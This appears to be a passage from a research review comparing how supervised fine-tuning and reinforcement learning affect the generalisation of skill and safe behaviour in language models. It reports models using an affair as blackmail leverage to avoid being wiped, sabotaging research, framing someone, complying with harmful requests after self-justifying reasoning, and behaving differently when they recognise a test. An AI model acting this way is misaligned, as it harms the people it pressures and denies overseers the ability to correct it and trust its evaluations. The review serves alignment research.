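RLHF made answers more alike in all four models, so the effect isn't confined to summaries. The bonus recovered between a sixth and a half of the lost distance. Every model's MT-Bench score also rose slightly, and answers on MT-Bench became more varied. The gains are small and have no margins of error, but they don't suggest that extra variety harms performance on new inputs. It is unknown whether RLHF could keep all of SFT's variety and still perform as well.

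*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a version of GRPO to train a model to vary its answers only when the user wants variety. During training, Qwen3-8B answers each prompt six times, each time with an instruction assigning it a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the answers, and those that pass a threshold earn an extra reward, which is larger the more an answer differs from the most similar of the other five. The threshold is based on the starting model's scores on the same prompt. Users can leave out the role to get an ordinary answer.

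When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the starting model about 18. Embedding distance on held-out open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven general tests, without roles, rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. More than four-fifths of that improvement came from two multiple-choice tests. The starting model had scored only 22 per cent on one of them, so some of the improvement may be due to better formatting.

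Both parts of the reward were necessary. When rewarded for quality alone, the model gave less varied answers than the starting model did when given the numbered roles. Rewarding variety alone produced the most varied answers, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

Greater variety still came with lower quality on unfamiliar tasks. When the model proposed scientific hypotheses, a task outside its training data, embedding distance (the measure of variety) rose from 0.14 to 0.55 and the quality score fell from 4.03 to 3.80. When it proposed future research papers, distance hardly changed (0.16 to 0.18), but quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. A version that reasoned before answering increased its distance on a creative writing test from 0.26 to 0.80, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

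## Does safe behaviour carry over as well as skill?

A model can fail on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. It may lack the necessary ability, as when a model trained on Reddit posts summarises a news article poorly. Or it may keep its ability but use it in a way its trainers did not intend, such as writing clear, accurate instructions for a crime. Win rates and accuracy can miss the second failure, because a judge of answer quality may well score those instructions highly.

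Few researchers have directly compared how well safe behaviour carries over after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues tested a shift from cybercrime to violence and found that PPO and GRPO did little better than SFT. Most other studies show that one method can fail or succeed, but not how the other would have done.

### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning improved their stronger models' performance in other subjects but also made the same models comply with more harmful requests.

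The safety test had 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. GPT-4.1 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The share of successful attacks rose substantially in all three models tested, although their training data consisted of mathematics.

To find out which part of the data was responsible, the researchers trained the models on the same problems and final solutions but removed the exploratory reasoning. Safety then declined much less, so the mathematical content can't be the main cause. Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. After training on long reasoning, a typical response opened with a warning, reasoned that the request might serve "educational purposes", and ended with harmful details along with caveats. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles, and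 had come to treat refusal as one of them.

An automatic search found this kind of self-justification in 6.3 per cent of one model's responses before training, 31.0 per cent after training without long reasoning, and 67.3 per cent after training with it. The search flags responses that contain more than two telltale phrases, and longer responses have more room for them, so length probably explains some of the difference.

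This is evidence that SFT can weaken refusals, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on the same problems would have preserved them. An automatic check of mathematics answers doesn't reward refusing a harmful request, and long reasoning might weaken refusals however the model learned it.

### From chat to acting with tools

Going from conversation to agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own using tools such as email, is a bigger change than going from one kind of question to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on fictional agentic dilemmas.

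In one scenario, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some responses, the model reasoned that being wiped would stop it from serving American interests, and concluded that its best option was to use the affair as leverage.

The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat RLHF without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues say that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but was not enough for agentic tasks. So RLHF can produce behaviour that is good on familiar inputs but doesn't carry over to very different ones. There was no comparison with an SFT model trained on the same chats, so this doesn't show that RLHF generalises worse than SFT.

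The researchers considered whether some part of the training had taught the model to misbehave. They concluded that it misbehaved mainly because, in situations its safety training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also found that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model without special preparation. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so training on coding or other skills could still have contributed to the misbehaviour.

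### Which safety training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem, mostly with SFT because it let them compare many datasets quickly. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took an unethical action in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. All the trained models in this table used SFT:

| Examples used for SFT | Amount of data (tokens) | Unethical actions |
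|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of the answers | | 19% |

The second row is surprising because training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. The researchers got better answers by giving the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained more of its ethical reasons in the set written with the extra instructions.

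In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. One user, who is responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity, asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The conversation is nothing like blackmailing Kyle, yet these examples worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas.

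The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of topic. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

A broader automatic assessment of misbehaviour separated the two approaches. There, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on similar dilemmas brought no general improvement, even though the larger dataset had cut unethical actions on the original tests to about 1 per cent. A developer looking only at those tests would have thought the two models equally safe. The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than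 Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. (The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker.)

These results are evidence against the idea that SFT can teach only narrow habits. But they come from the best of many datasets, which the researchers refined by repeatedly checking the same three tests. The rates of about 1 per cent are therefore probably slightly too low, although the broader assessment gives some reassurance.

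Two other kinds of training helped:

- **Documents and stories.** The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, followed by SFT on ordinary chat. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail. Training on documents uses the same next-token loss as SFT but has no prompts with example answers, so it is closer to further pretraining. In a smaller model, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.
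- **More varied reinforcement learning.** The original tasks were harmful requests in a plain chat. The researchers kept the users' messages but added descriptions of tools and more complicated background instructions to some of the tasks. The model never needed the tools. Even so, its behaviour in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster during training.

The second result resembles what Lin, Sang and colleagues found with SFT on card games and Sokoban, where varying the instructions made a model respond to new ones. Varied prompts seem to help both methods.

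The closest thing to a direct comparison is a remark by Kutasov and colleagues, made without figures, that they got similar results when they used the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. This suggests that the choice of prompts and the standard of good behaviour matter more here than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

That standard is difficult to get right for either method. When the researchers used RLHF's reward model to select the SFT examples, the result was even worse than the 15 per cent in the table. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas, which would be another case of a reward model making errors on unfamiliar inputs. RLHF with the same reward model would presumably have had the same problem.

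### How far to trust the tests

Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples, since most of the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried worked less well. Anthropic's alignment training combines documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, so the assessment isn't specific to any one method.

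A model may recognise a test of safe behaviour and act differently because of it, which is mostly not a problem for tests of summarisation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models even though they gave inaccurate rates of misbehaviour.

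Claude Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it can't have read about that test. It could still have noticed that the situation looked staged. A model's written reasoning can reveal this, but Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning.

### When reinforcement learning selects the wrong behaviour

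Reinforcement learning can also worsen behaviour on new inputs while improving it on the training inputs. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) designed a model in which this happens in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

They took a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the labels made no difference to the correct answer. The researchers then wrote example answers in two styles, which they named Alice and Bob:

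| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "I am Alice", then the correct answer | "I am Alice", then a refusal |
| Bob | "I am Bob", then a refusal | "I am Bob", then the correct answer |

After SFT on equal numbers of both, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest, whichever label it saw. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.

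The model still had the knowledge needed for label B, since it could answer the same questions under label A. Training had changed which of two behaviours it used. When the researchers trained on label B instead, Bob's behaviour became dominant and accuracy on label A fell sharply.

The explanation treats the model as a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours $\pi_i$:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

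Let $r_i$ be the average reward that behaviour $i$ earns on the training questions, and let $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ be the average for the whole mixture. If reinforcement learning can adjust only the numbers $\eta_i$, following the gradient changes each one at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Suppose Alice gets 60 per cent of the label A questions right and Bob, who refuses them all, gets none. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.3, so Alice's $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Alice has almost all the weight. The formula doesn't include performance on label B, so training doesn't penalise a behaviour for failing there.

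Barzdukas and colleagues also prove from the formula that, among behaviours tied for the highest reward, whichever starts with more weight increases its lead. Suppose a third behaviour, Carol, answers correctly under both labels and earns exactly as much as Alice on label A. If Alice starts with more weight, reinforcement learning on label A would favour Alice over Carol, although Carol is the behaviour the developer wants.

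The experiments included no Carol, so reinforcement learning had to select between two behaviours that each refused half the questions. It could hardly have produced a model that answered under both labels without teaching something new. A version with dates had the same limitation. SFT created three behaviours, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 and then 2026 shifted the model to the later cut-offs, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. None of the three behaviours answered questions from 2027, so selecting a different one could not raise accuracy.

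Barzdukas and colleagues were thinking of a more worrying possibility, in which a model behaves well only on tasks it recognises as training. Further training might then mainly make it better at recognising those tasks. They don't claim that their small model works this way, and it involves no planning or intention.

Accuracy on the untrained questions also fell to zero in three models besides the original small one (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. It fell less completely when the two behaviours were marked by reasoning in English or Chinese instead of by announcing a name. The researchers made these changes one at a time and found it difficult to combine them, so it is unclear how often anything similar happens in ordinary training.

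The selection argument also applies to SFT. If the researchers had continued with SFT on Alice's correct answers to label A questions, this would also have increased Alice's weight, because only Alice could have produced those answers. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can raise a training score while destroying good behaviour elsewhere, but they give no reason to expect SFT on the same questions to be safer.
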